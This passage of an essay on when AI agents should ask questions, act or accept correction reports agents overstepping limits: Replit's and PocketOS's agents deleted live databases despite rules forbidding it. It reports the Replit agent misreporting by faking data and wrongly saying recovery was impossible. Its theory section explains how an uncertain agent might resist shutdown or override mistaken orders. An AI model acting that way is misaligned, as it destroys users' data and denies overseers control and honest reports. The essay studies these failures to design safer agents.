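| No reward for informative questions | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No timing reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model learns to ask mainly from the timing reward. The other reward mostly makes the questions more useful, and it relies on the frozen copy to score them. When the model under training scored its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607, probably because the standard kept shifting as the model changed.

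The model asks a question on 26% of clear requests (last column), and only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, it would therefore ask on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so around six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. The timing reward partly explains this. If a request has probability $p$ of being ambiguous, the average timing reward is $0.3p - 0.3(1-p)$ for asking and $-0.3p$ for not asking, so this reward alone favours asking whenever $p$ is above one third. The threshold would have been one half if a direct answer to a clear request had also earned 0.3.

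The starting model matters too. With the same rewards, Gemma-2-9B asked questions on 81.3% of the ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of the clear ones, so about one in six of its questions would be unnecessary. Its answer score was almost as high, at 0.774. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### Asking for what people know

A relevant question doesn't help the agent if the person can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) gives the example of a question about the internal state of a program's cache manager, which may be relevant but which most users can't answer. It contrasts this with "Can you provide more details?", which anyone can answer but which gives the agent little guidance. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could observe, such as an error message.

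They trained a small model with rewards for both relevance and answerability. They counted a question as answerable if the original problem description contained the answer, which is only a rough guide to what a real user knows. A coding agent solved 36.8% of a set of incomplete software problems with the small model's questions, matching its result with GPT-5's. The small model asked 3.0 questions per problem, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. As in Deng and colleagues' tests, extra questions often stopped helping or did harm. The data-team agent also has to judge what people can answer when it chooses between asking a table's owner "Which jobs read this table?" and "Do you use this table for any report?" The owner is more likely to know the answer to the second question.

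### Changing the instructions

In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions of several commercial coding agents and tested the agents on HiL-Bench. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, passed 7% of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, passed 3%. Both had built-in tools for asking questions but seldom used them, partly because the surrounding software sometimes discouraged or blocked questions after the agent moved from planning to implementation.

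The researchers added a guide on when and how to ask, repeated the advice in the main instructions, and supplied a second tool for asking. They then varied the wording. One version let the agent skip a question if it could resolve the matter from the code, while a stricter version required it to ask even where the code implied an answer. The stricter wording raised Claude Code's pass rate by 22% in relative terms, which is at most three percentage points because the rate was so low, and had no effect on Codex's.

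Another version combined the stricter rule with the words "MUST ask" and a warning that the agent would fail otherwise. Codex went from asking 0.5 questions per run to 4.7, and its success rate rose from 7% of tasks to 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per run and succeeded on 12% of tasks. Its best result with any wording was 15%. Some instructions that helped one agent made another worse, so a company would have to retest the wording whenever it changed its agent or model.

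The result for Codex is impressive, but the instructions suit HiL-Bench unusually well. In that benchmark, the agent will fail if it doesn't ask, and the answer to a blocker is never in the code, so a rule against inferring anything from the code does no harm. On a data team, the same rule would make the agent ask colleagues for information that is already in the read log. A better rule for the deletion request would name the cases in which the agent must ask, for example "Before deleting a table, confirm with its current owner that nobody needs it, even if the log shows no reads."

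### Giving the job of noticing to a second agent

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) splits the work between two agents, one that edits the code and one that checks the work history for missing information. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tasks were real software problems with details removed from their descriptions. The pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

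According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, the model solved 54.8% of tasks when it couldn't ask and 70.4% with the full descriptions. The single agent recovered 6.4 of the 15.6 percentage points lost to missing information, and the pair recovered 14.6. The pair asked questions on 69% of the tasks. It solved 76.9% of the rest, close to the 77.6% solved by the agent without questions, so not asking on those tasks did little harm. The pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages, whereas the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had probably already built on a wrong assumption.

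With Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the pair also solved 69.4% of tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of tasks and put 8.7 questions to the user each time, compared with 3.1 for Claude. Splitting the work doesn't by itself keep the number of questions low, and *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach often misses necessary questions on another coding benchmark. CONTRA first collects a wide range of possible questions and then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves, a filter close to the value-of-information test. When limited to five questions, it had the best combined score for finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones with all four models tested.

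The data team could have a second agent read the plan before any deletion and look for unchecked assumptions, for example that the listed owner still works there.

### Questions that please

A reward can also encourage questions that people like but don't need. Part of CollabLLM's reward is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. On the writing task, a rating of this kind doubled after training, from 0.46 to 0.92, while the document's similarity to the target text rose only from 32.2 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale. The rating rose partly because the model was trained to raise a similar one. Some users valued the conversation itself, and one praised the model for raising points they had never considered. Such questions are welcome when someone is writing a personal statement, but a data agent with the same habit might ask its boss thoughtful questions about the future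 of the catalogue without mentioning the auditors.

Measuring the final result and penalizing use of the user's time both reduce this risk. CollabLLM does both, but its penalty depends on the amount of text, so one short question to a busy person is barely penalized. HiL-Bench's reward deducts 0.1 for a useless question and nothing for a useful one. None of these training methods adjusts the penalty according to who is interrupted and when.

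### What a simulated user teaches

An agent trained on simulated users also learns how useful their answers are. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o, which played the user, with smaller models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the results barely changed. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and it asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. In a check of eight conversations, this smaller model gave the reply it was supposed to give only once. When asked "Which expense?", for example, it named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs.

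Unreliable answers in training can teach an agent not to ask. Not asking is reasonable if its future colleagues are equally unreliable, but harmful if they know the answers. Training on HiL-Bench, where the answers are always exact, is more likely to teach an agent to trust answers too much, because it has no reason to check what a table's owner says against the log.

### From listed gaps to unwritten rules

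A model trained to ask questions in one subject may also ask them in others. After training on coding conversations, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in a reading test it had not trained on, up from 16%. But it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%, so part of the increase was a general readiness to ask. CIGAsk's model asked for clarification on only 6% to 9% of unfamiliar trivia questions. CIGAsk retrained the model on each of the other ambiguous datasets, so those results show that the method works on other data, but they don't show whether a trained model can move to a new setting.

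In all these tests, the simulated user always holds the missing fact, so the agent never has to work out whom to ask. In a company, different people hold different facts. On the data team, the boss knows what "customer tables" means, a finance manager knows about the quarterly report, and perhaps only a former employee knew why the table exists. The training rewards also need an answer key, such as HiL-Bench's list of blockers or CIGAsk's right answers and ambiguity labels, and nobody has one for an organisation's unwritten rules.

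A company could build a partial set of training cases from past corrections. If an agent deleted a table and finance complained, the record contains the task, the missing fact and the person who knew it, which is enough to reward a later agent for asking that person first. But these cases would cover only mistakes that somebody noticed. An agent could score perfectly on them and still have no reason to ask about a table that lawyers need once every few years, because no agent has yet been corrected for deleting it.

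## Acting on an assumption without asking

Even an agent trained to ask good questions will act on most of its assumptions without asking anyone. To clean up 100 tables, the data-team agent has to decide what counts as a read, whether a copy is a separate table, how far back to look in the log, and dozens of similar matters. If it asked about each one, its boss would finish sooner by doing the job alone. If the owner of the tables takes two days to reply and the agent stops work each time, five questions in a row would delay the job by two working weeks.

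People who receive too many requests may also start approving them without reading, which is often called approval fatigue. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. OpenAI gives no measurements, but even a moderate effect would matter. Suppose each of the 100 tables is 90% likely to be unused, so about ten are in use. As before, a correct deletion adds 10, a wrong one subtracts 400 and a question subtracts 5. If the owner reads every request and answers correctly, asking about all the tables is worth 900 − 500 = 400. If the owner approves half of the requests unread, the agent deletes about five tables that people need, and the total falls to 900 − 500 − 2,000 = −1,600, which is worse than leaving every table alone.

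### When a mistake can be undone

The agent can also ask fewer questions by choosing reversible actions. Instead of deleting a table, it can move the table to an archive, where no report can read it but an engineer can restore it within an hour. Suppose archiving an unused table gains 10, the same as deleting it, while archiving a table that someone needs loses 20.

| | Table is unused (90%) | Table is used (10%) | Expected value |
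|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −400 | −31 |
| Archive now | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Ask, then archive if unused | 10 − 5 | 0 − 5 | 4 |

The agent should now act without asking, because the question still costs 5 and the value of information has fallen from 9 to 2. Knowing the truth would spare the company an average loss of only 2.

More generally, if the agent is right with probability $p$, a mistake costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, acting beats asking a well-informed owner when

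$$(1-p)\,L < c$$

To act without asking, the agent needs to be more than 75% sure when a mistake would mean a loss of 20, and more than 98.75% sure when the loss would be 400. At 90% confidence, it should act without asking if the loss would be less than 50.

A reversible action also makes overconfidence less harmful. The agent that was 99% sure when it should have been 90% sure lost 35 by deleting the table instead of asking. If it can archive the table, it makes the same choice at either confidence level, so its overconfidence does no harm. A company that doubts its agent's calibration therefore has an extra reason to give it reversible options.

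The example works only if archiving serves the boss's purpose. If the boss wants to reduce privacy risk, an archived copy leaves most of the risk in place. If archiving gained only 3, its expected value would be 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7, and asking the owner and then deleting would again be better.

The loss of 20 also assumes that somebody notices the missing table. If a report treats a missing table as an empty one, it will print wrong totals without an error message, and nobody will know to restore the table. If the company erases its archive after 60 days, archiving a table that a yearly audit needs only delays its loss. An agent that archives 100 tables because of one faulty log may also break many reports at once, so it makes sense to archive a few first and wait before archiving more.

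In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the agent offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI also prefers actions that the agent can reverse by itself to those that a person would have to reverse. That preference makes sense for the archive too, since a large part of the harm from a mistake is the hour an engineer spends undoing it.

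### Ways to act while unsure

An agent that goes ahead can state its assumptions so that someone can object. For example, it might write to its boss, "I'm treating a table as unused if nothing except backups has read it for 90 days. That gives 14 tables, which I'll archive on Thursday." In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent planning a business trip lists a budget of $4,000, its assumption that the traveller prefers non-stop flights, and a 24-hour limit for the bookings. It asks for corrections before buying anything.

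There is little evidence that stating assumptions helps. Wen and colleagues' research agents usually stated their assumptions when they noticed a gap, but their reports still fell well short. Nobody in those tests could reply, so the tests show only that writing an assumption down doesn't fix it. The statement has to reach someone who can correct it while there is still time to act. An agent also can't state an assumption it hasn't noticed making, and the tests of questioning suggest that agents miss many.

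Sometimes an agent can take an action that is acceptable under either reading of an instruction. Suppose it is told to archive unused "customer tables," which could mean tables about customers or tables that customers can see. Of the unused tables, 40 fit the first meaning, 25 fit the second, and 18 fit both. The agent can archive those 18 and then ask one question to settle the other 29. When uncertainty persists, OpenAI recommends making assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios. In a similar example from Anthropic, a company tells Claude to use only formal English, and a customer then writes in French. The company may have wanted formality or English, so Claude might reply formally in both languages.

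Neither company reports testing this practice. Tao and colleagues' search agents often failed when they guessed at an ambiguous step, which is a reason not to rely on a single interpretation. But a search usually needs one answer, so those agents had no equivalent of the 18 tables.

In a dry run, the agent lists the changes it would make without making them. This can expose a command that would affect 400 tables instead of 14, or one aimed at the wrong database. It can't reveal that the auditors need a table the agent intended to change. A blocking period like Meta's is a better way to find out whether anyone needs a table. A backup helps after either kind of error, if it survives the error and someone has checked that it can be restored.

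Batching means collecting questions into one message and continuing with other work. Suppose each separate question places a burden of 5 units on the person asked, 4 from the interruption and 1 from answering. Ten separate questions then add up to 50 units, while one message containing all ten adds up to 14, or 1.4 per question. In the example of archiving a table, the owner's answer was worth 2 units, which is less than the 5 for a separate question but more than the 1.4 for a place in the batch.

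The HiL-Bench results suggest that a list of questions written before the agent looks at anything will miss most of what it needs. Waiting until the end to ask is also risky, because the agent may already have built on a wrong assumption, as Edwards and Schuster's single agent probably often did. For the cleanup, the agent could read the catalogue and the logs first, send its questions, and archive the clear cases while it waits. How well this works when people take two days to reply is unknown.

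Some steps remain irreversible, and the agent should confirm those just before it takes them. By then it knows exactly what it is about to do, and the approval is less likely to be out of date when it acts. The request should state what will happen and any reason to stop, such as "This permanently deletes 14 tables. A finance job read one of them in February," because a tired reader can't check anything in a bare "Proceed?" If the list of tables changes after the owner approves it, the agent should ask again.

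The clearest support for this timing comes from failures such as one in Deng and colleagues' tests, where the agent asked about a customer's $600 limit only after buying the upgrade. OpenAI asks its models to lean towards confirming before a potentially costly action if the instruction seems at odds with what the user wants, if the user may have made a slip such as leaving out "not", or if it is unclear where the instruction came from.

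### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds that the agent ignored explicit instructions and fabricated data to cover up the error.

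The agent later said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. That account may be inaccurate, but it suggests the agent probably believed, wrongly, that the empty results meant the database was empty or broken and needed fixing. A query can also return nothing because it has the wrong filter or connects to the wrong database. Counting the rows in each table would have helped the agent distinguish between these causes without changing anything. The freeze should have stopped the agent whatever it believed about the data.

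The agent also mistakenly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let the agent plan and talk but not change anything. Separating the databases limits the damage even when the agent misunderstands its situation, so it is a stronger fix than giving the agent another instruction.

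The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is better documented. Jer Crane, the developer behind PocketOS, had given the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude, a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy separate from the live system. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) recounts that the agent found a credential that did not match. Without asking, it searched for a fix and found an access token in an unrelated file.

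Published accounts of the incident describe what went wrong next:

1. Somebody had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage volumes at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. The agent assumed that its actions would affect only staging, because its task was in staging. It didn't check which environment the volume belonged to.
3. It sent one command to delete the volume, which held the live database.
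4. Railway at that time kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so the command deleted those as well. The newest copy elsewhere was three months old.

The agent could have tested the false belief in the second step by looking up the volume's identifier to see what used it, a read-only check that takes seconds. It could also have asked Crane, who could have answered in a sentence. The mismatched credential was a warning that the agent's picture of the environment was wrong somewhere, but the agent treated it as an obstacle.

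Here too, the agent had already been instructed not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. If the agent thought it was deleting something disposable in staging, it may not have recognised that the rule covered the command. A rule that depends on the agent's judgement of what is destructive can fail when that judgement is wrong.

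This is a good reason to put some limits outside the model. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made it reversible. On the data team, the agent's account could be allowed to archive but not delete, and a person could run the final deletion from an approved list. The two cases show that a mistaken belief about where an action will take effect can do more harm than a misunderstanding of the request. They became news because they went badly, so they aren't evidence of how often agents make such mistakes.

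### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the effects of their actions. The October 2025 Model Spec relies mainly on an agreed "scope of autonomy" for this. Before a complex task, the agent and the user settle which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or disturb, and when it must pause. The product's design can set the scope, or the agent can propose one.

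OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. The agent may not go beyond the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest, and the same limits apply to any agents it delegates work to. For the cleanup, the scope might let the agent archive up to 20 tables by Friday, exclude anything belonging to finance, and forbid deletion. The boss approves once instead of 20 times. But the scope depends on what the boss and the agent know when they write it, and they might not think to exclude the table that the lawyers use.

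Within the scope, OpenAI wants the agent to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, when it sends emails, spends money or expands access to data. The agent should treat these effects as real even if it suspects it is in a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. This last rule discourages carelessness in environments that look like tests, though it would not have prevented the related failure at PocketOS, where the agent was wrong about which system it was changing.

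OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 to help models use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. A new section covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories, files and tool outputs. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the section's main rules. The model should not use a piece of context just because it is available, and should consider whether it might be out of date, misread or meant for a different audience. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority.

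These rules fit the data team well. If the boss said last month, "Just drop the tmp tables, don't bother asking", that was permission for one job. An agent that stores it as a general preference is assuming permission that nobody gave. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the agent should disclose its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays invoices automatically checks with the user first if the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent still has permission to pay invoices, but the new details undermine the belief that permission was based on.

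Past requests can also conflict with present ones. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a chocolate cake. Ordering the cake immediately ignores the earlier request, while refusing gives that request too much weight. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait a little before deciding. According to the report, models should also carry corrections forward so people don't have to repeat them.

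The revision also moved the rule on side effects from root level, where no instruction in a conversation can override it, to user level, where the user can explicitly set it aside. But OpenAI now requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms allow. For example, it isn't obvious that a request to delete tables also permits breaking another department's quarterly report.

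Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change of level but also reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. A more useful criticism here is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details arguably has an obvious answer too. A harder example would be a supplier who has changed only the name on the account.

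### What Anthropic asks of its models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) serves a similar purpose but relies more on judgement. In it, Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude with a new employee who receives an instruction without a reason. If an airline said not to discuss the weather, a new employee would probably assume that it didn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow the instruction. Claude should give a business the same benefit of the doubt, but less as the potential for harm grows.

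This comparison works well for unexplained rules. If the data team tells the agent never to touch tables whose names begin with "fin", the agent should comply without demanding an explanation. The comparison is less helpful for the request to delete unused tables, because that request makes sense and the danger lies in facts that neither the boss nor the agent has mentioned. A sensible new employee would also know they were new and might ask a colleague before deleting anything.

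Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that people hold without stating them. Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and avoid piling up assumptions about what someone really wants. They hold actions that Claude takes on its own initiative to a higher standard than those someone requested. Anthropic also says that checking in or asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks would make Claude annoying and less useful. It says Claude should not cause severe or irreversible harm in the course of a task, even if asked.

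Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that performing well and safely can be hard for agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, particularly when it is unclear who has which role. They ask Claude to use discernment and expect Anthropic to provide more detailed guidance later. They also want Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not as commands. An agent that finds a catalogue note reading "safe to delete" should therefore treat it as evidence about the table, but still needs permission to delete the table from someone entitled to give it.

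OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to infer the purpose of a request, avoid trivial questions and take more care when a mistake would be permanent. OpenAI's scope is easier to enforce, because software can block an action that exceeds a spending limit or comes after a deadline. Anthropic's approach should adapt better to situations that nobody listed in advance, but it is harder to check whether a model has used good judgement. Askell and Carlsmith accept this trade-off, and say that firm rules make the most sense when errors would be very serious or when individual judgement may not be reliable enough. By that standard, even a model that mostly relies on judgement should have a firm rule on permanently deleting company data.

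Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies admit that the models sometimes fall short. OpenAI has measured how often its models follow the Model Spec, and reports 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything in the document, including tone and personality, so a model could score well and still delete the wrong table. Trinh and colleagues tested more directly whether agents ask for missing information, and found that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code seldom did so by default.

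## Why an uncertain agent accepts correction, and when it stops

Suppose the data-team agent is about to delete a table and its boss writes "Stop". OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to comply, but a developer might also hope that the agent's own reasoning would favour complying. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have shown that it can, because an agent that is unsure what people want gains from letting them overrule it, much as it gains from asking them questions. But this incentive has limits, which an agent can reach in ordinary office work.

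### Learning the goal from a person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot (here, any AI agent) both act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. To earn a high reward, the robot has to work out what the person wants, so it treats everything the person does, including giving instructions and corrections, as evidence about $\theta$.

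The game is a form of POMDP in which $\theta$ is a hidden part of the state, so the robot can act optimally using only its current belief, without the history behind it.

The person also has a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two items of stationery, and a robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Two paperclips are then worth 1.04, and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two paperclips will probably make 90 more, worth 46.8, while a robot that sees one of each may make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.04 to set a better example. A boss who knows that the agent generalises from corrections might likewise correct the most instructive mistake first.

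The robot benefits only if it recognises that the person is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) builds on this idea with a robot that interprets a person's actions as attempts to inform it. The method solves the full game exactly for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. A boss's one-word answer about what "customer tables" means might be such a step, but learning a company's unwritten rules would take more than one.

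An assistance game also has only one person, who knows the goal. But on the data team, the boss wants fewer tables and finance wants its reports to keep working. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that when several people have different goals, some may mislead the agent to get their way. For example, finance could call every table essential. The paper explores whether people mislead the agent less when they must make choices that leave them worse off to do it.

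### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), also by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, reduces the question of correction to a single decision. An agent is considering an action worth $u$ to a person, but it doesn't know $u$. It has three options:

- act without permission, which is worth $E[u]$ on average;
- do nothing, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the agent off.

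A person who knows $u$ and chooses well will allow the action only when $u$ is positive. The third option is therefore worth $E[\max(u,0)]$, and its advantage over the better of the other two is

$$\Delta = E[\max(u,0)] - \max(E[u],\,0)$$

This is never negative, because $\max(u,0)$ is always at least as large as both $u$ and 0. It is zero only when the agent is certain of the sign of $u$, having ruled out either any benefit or any harm.

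In the deletion example, $u$ is 10 if the table is unused (90% likely) and −400 if someone uses it. An agent acting alone would leave the table, so deference is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. That equals the value of perfect information, because the agent can learn everything it needs to know from the owner's decision.

$\Delta$ also equals the smaller of the expected gain from good deletions (9 here) and the expected loss from bad ones (40 here). By deferring, an agent that would otherwise leave the table gets to make the good deletions, while one that would otherwise delete it avoids the bad ones. At 99% confidence the expected gain is 9.9 and the expected loss is 4, so deference is worth 4, falling to zero at 100% confidence.

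The agent must also believe that the person's decision depends on $u$. If it treats being switched off as a random event, deferring can't beat the better of its other two options. The agent has a reason to preserve the person's ability to say "Stop" if it treats the word as evidence about $u$, but not if it treats it as an interruption.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. A developer could strengthen the agent's incentive to accept correction by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then make worse decisions. In their simulations, this effect grew as the agent had more actions to choose from.

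### Orders from people who make mistakes

In an example from the same paper, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler's decision is weak evidence of whether the car is doing it.

Database owners are more reliable, but they also make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether or not anyone uses the table. Letting the owner decide is then worth

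$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.1 \times 400 \times e = 9 - 49e$$

This is positive as long as $e$ is below about 18%. Above that, the agent does better to leave the table alone. The limit changes with the agent's confidence:

| Confidence that the table is unused | What the agent would do alone | Value of deference to a faultless owner | Error rate above which deference doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
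| 50% | Leave it | 5 | 2% |
| 90% | Leave it | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | Delete it | 4 | 29% |
| 99.9% | Delete it | 0.4 | 4% |

The agent's behavior beyond the limit matters more than the limit itself. An agent that is 50% or 90% sure stops relying on the owner's approval and leaves the table alone, which is safe. But an agent that is 99.9% sure and thinks the owner errs 5% of the time will delete the table without permission, and if it is overconfident, it does so when it most needs correcting.

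*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives a series of orders from a person. After each order, the agent updates its estimate of what the person wants, then either obeys or takes the action its estimate implies is best. If the person always gives the best order, the best agent always obeys. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the agent's model is correct, the agent can do better than blind obedience, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it eventually follows only the best orders.

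For example, a boss who has always protected recent data might order the deletion of "orders_2024" when only "orders_2014" is out of date. An agent that had learned the boss's priorities could recognise the mistake. In the model, the agent can only obey or do something else, but a real agent should ask the boss.

The advantage of disobedience depends on the agent knowing what the person cares about. In simulations with ten relevant considerations, an agent that was missing some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. An agent that also tracked irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents too many considerations rather than too few.

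Missing considerations lead to disobedience. Suppose the agent thinks the boss cares only about storage and privacy. Deleting a table does best on both, leaving it does worst on both, and archiving it is halfway between, so no weighting of the two makes archiving the single best choice. If the boss then orders a table archived because of the auditors, the agent will conclude that the boss has made a mistake, however often the boss repeats the order.

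They suggest checking for this problem by making the agent obey at first. During the first ten orders, for example, it records whether its model could have made sense of each order on its own. If the model often fails, it is probably missing something, and the agent should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of agents with missing considerations and did no harm to the others. The check relies on a way of estimating preferences that makes the agent follow a first order whenever any set of preferences in its model would justify it.

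### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the agent defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this reason disappears once the agent has learned all it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games.

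The argument starts with an agent that considers three possible goals equally likely, with no outcome that is good for all three. The agent begins to pursue the first goal and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It infers that the first goal is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each. At this point, shutting down looks best, because people will then pursue the right goal, probably with reasonable success. If the agent keeps going and aims for a compromise, it will probably do badly by either goal.

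But the agent could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it is more capable than the people, it should expect this to work better than leaving the job to them. An agent that expects to learn the right goal later therefore has a reason to resist being switched off now.

A similar choice could arise on the data team. If the owner errs 5% of the time, letting the owner decide is worth $9 - 49 \times 0.05$, or about 6.6. But if the agent could learn for certain from finance's records whether anyone needs the table, it could get the full 9 by reading them and ignoring the owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person's decision the only source of information in their game, but they acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

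One reply is that an agent that has learned the right goal no longer needs an off switch. Arbital largely accepts this, and says that if we knew how to build an agent that would reliably learn the right values, we could let it learn. But people want an off switch in case they have built the agent wrongly. An agent that learns a wrong goal will resist correction just as it would if it had started with that goal.

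Arbital argues that trying to keep the agent uncertain by giving it a goal it can't discover through observation would defeat the purpose, because the agent would have no reason to defer. The agent defers to people because it thinks their behaviour reflects the right goal, and if it does, the agent can learn the goal by watching them.

A more practical reply for an office agent is that its learning doesn't have to end. Assistance games usually treat the person's goal as fixed, but companies change their priorities. An agent that expects such changes will remain somewhat uncertain, though its uncertainty may be too small to matter. At 99.9% confidence, deference is worth only 0.4, far less than what the agent loses by asking a question, so it stops asking long before it has learned everything.

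### Errors in the agent's own model

A developer's mistake in building the agent can remove its incentive to accept correction from the start. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates this with a sign error. Suppose a developer records the loss of 400 from deleting a table in use as a gain of 400. The agent is still only 90% sure that the table is unused, but it now expects to gain from deleting it either way, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer. Deferring has no value to the agent, and has negative value if the owner might refuse by mistake. When the owner does refuse, the agent treats the refusal as a mistake.

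In Carey's example, the agent has a 10% chance of containing such an error. A correct agent can gain at most 2. A faulty agent loses 50 in half of its cases, or 5% of all cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The person therefore has an expected net loss no matter what orders they give. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it.

Programming the agent to obey the shutdown command regardless of its own calculations raises the expected result to 0.9. But a faulty agent will then avoid situations where the command works, if it can. A large reward for shutting down leads a correct agent to shut down for no reason. A reward that only replaces what the agent would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch leaves the agent worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain.

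Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that developers can verify, that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong, and that the agent has no incentive to remove. Restricting the data-team agent's account provides similar protection, as long as the agent can't bypass the restriction with a stray token like the one at PocketOS.

A faulty model can also pass the check that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose the agent's model treats archiving and deleting as one action, "remove". While the agent is obeying orders, the boss repeatedly tells it to archive tables. The model predicts "remove" every time, so it appears perfectly accurate. Once the agent is free to act on its own, it carries out "remove" by deleting tables.

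Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that deference can fail even when the agent's goals are correct. In one example, an assistant considers booking a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and letting her decide is worth 40.5. But if the assistant has a 2% chance of mistaking her "yes" for "no" or the reverse, letting her decide is worth about 39.7, and it should book without asking.

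Neth also questions whether agents will always value information. The proof that free information can't hurt assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating can require an impractical amount of computation, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes, and refusing free information may then be rational. An agent that is especially averse to the worst outcome may also refuse, because the evidence could mislead it. The concern about updating mistakes seems reasonably strong for language models, since extra conversation can distract them. But Neth acknowledges that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these theories, so a proof about ideal agents doesn't settle what a language model will do.

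### When the agent sees more than the person

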